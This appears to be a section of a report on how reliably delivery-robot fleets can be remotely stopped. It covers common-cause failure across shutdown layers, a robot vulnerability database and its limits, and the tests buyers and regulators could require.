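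A contest at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference, suggests that robots rarely withstand this kind of attack. The Robot Report describes 25 successful solutions by 16 teams. Teams solved every core challenge except an advanced problem involving cryptography and firmware. Contest organisers usually design their puzzles to be solvable, so the results do not show how often attacks on commercial robots succeed. But they fit the evidence from consoles that a lock in well-protected hardware lasts longer than one in ordinary software. VicOne, the security company that reported the results, concluded that testers should examine the whole robot as well as its separate parts.

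### Layers that fail together

The delivery operator has several ways to disable a robot, so it may still be able to stop the robot if one fails. Suppose it has three, and each misses 10% of the robots it should stop. If the misses are independent, a recall would leave 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the robots running, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that 5% of the time, a single cause defeats all three layers at once. The combined miss rate can't fall below 5%, or 50 robots in 1,000, however well the layers work otherwise. Each layer could still have a 10% miss rate overall, so testing each layer separately would give the same results as before. A fourth layer with the same weakness would miss those 50 robots too, whereas making the shared cause half as common would stop about 25 of them.

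Safety engineers often have to assume what share of failures in their backup systems have a common cause. In one calculation, Ding and colleagues conservatively assume 10% for duplicated parts. If the same share applied to the three layers, 1% of robots would escape all of them for a shared reason. The combined miss rate would be about 1.1%, or 11 times the rate for independent layers. This convention is meant for parts that break down, and it may be far too optimistic about an attacker, who will search for a weakness the layers share.

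In the delivery fleet, stop commands and leases both depend on the lease timer, so a flaw in its code could defeat both. Withdrawing the hosted model doesn't depend on the timer, but a thief can substitute another model. Sending staff to collect the robot depends on neither the timer nor the hosted model, which is a good reason to keep a record of where each robot was last seen.

Products from different suppliers can also share a flaw. The Hacker News' *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (2026) reports that one mistake in CODESYS, a software package for industrial controllers, affects 26 products, and that fixes were available for 13. An operator that buys its timers and motor drives from different companies to keep them independent might still find that both use the same package.

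Testers can look for shared causes of failure by recording which layers fail in each trial. If the stop command and the lease each fail in 100 of 1,000 trials, and the failures are independent, both should fail in about 10 trials. If both fail in 40, the failures are probably connected. Testers can check more directly by switching off each clock, radio and power supply in turn and counting how many layers stop working.

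### What the vulnerability database can show

The operator can't test everything, so it needs to know where others have found flaws. On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to DEF CON, launched the public database of robot weaknesses cited earlier. The first analysis covers records up to 16 November.

Attackers could use 79.1% of the assessed weaknesses over a network or from nearby. An operator with time for only a few attack tests should therefore start with the radios, the app and the cloud accounts, where flaws are also most likely to affect many robots at once. Among those flaws, the operator should prioritize any that could cause physical harm. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the community put 81 of its 255 robot records, or 31.8%, in this category, though this is the community's judgement and not a count of proven attacks.

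Only 49.8% of the robot records had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software. An operator should plan for some flaws to stay unpatched for months or permanently. It can switch off the affected service or move the robots to a separate network. If a flaw could let thieves take over the main computer, the operator can also shorten the leases, though this causes more false stops.

Some makers do not want reports of security flaws. When the security company IOActive (2026) contacted three manufacturers about its latest findings, the exoskeleton maker Hypershell replied that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports or outside security research. When IOActive reported flaws to six robot makers in 2017, four replied. Two promised fixes but never delivered them, and one flaw took more than a year to patch.

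The database has several limits:

- It counts published flaws, not robots or attacks. A cheap robot that many researchers own will have more records than an expensive one that nobody has examined.
- The 79.1% covers drones and AI software as well as robots, while the 49.8% covers robots alone.
- A flaw without a confirmed fix may have one that the maker never announced. Conversely, a confirmed fix may be missing from most of the robots in use.
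- The people behind it have a commercial interest. According to CTFtime, a website that lists hacking contests, researchers from VicOne's robotics laboratory organise the community's events, and VicOne also helped build the database.

Comparisons over time will also be difficult. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly disclosures of software vulnerabilities doubled in 2026, and that half of those found by AI let an attacker run code remotely. If the number of recorded robot vulnerabilities doubles next year, the cause may be more searching rather than less secure robots.

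### What a buyer or regulator should ask for

A certificate or a statement that the robot has "secure remote shutdown" is not enough. A buyer should ask the supplier for:

- a demonstration on an ordinary production robot that the motors stay off after someone replaces the main computer and the battery
- the result of every trial, including failures and the longest delays, with the number of robots, the software version and the conditions
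- a report from outside specialists who tried to defeat the lock, stating how many hours they spent, what access they had and what they did not try
- a list of the keys, components and software that more than one layer relies on
- the date on which the supplier learned of each flaw, the date of the fix, and the share of robots that had installed it 30 days later
- records from existing fleets of every false stop, its cause and the time until release
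- the date when security updates will end, and a plan for releasing robots if the supplier closes

The operator should add its own records of key-holder drills, since the supplier can't know whether the operator's officers answer their phones.

A buyer can base tests of the radio link on an existing standard, IEC (2017), which requires functional checks of wireless machine controls and sets rules for lost communication and for resets. It also lists checks that a buyer might require of the system's installer. A draft revision that IEC circulated in November 2025 adds graded levels of protection against jamming and against recorded signals, though it may change before publication. The draft deals with the link between an operator's controls and a machine, so the buyer would still need separate tests of leases, replaced parts and key-holders.

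A regulator can go further and run its own test. It could pick 300 of the fleet's 1,000 robots at random and have the operator stop ten a day for a month, without telling the operator in advance which ones. If all 300 stop on time, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the fleet would fail under similar conditions. Robots that are out of contact must stay in the sample and meet the 24-hour limit, because otherwise the operator could leave out the robots most likely to keep walking in a recall.
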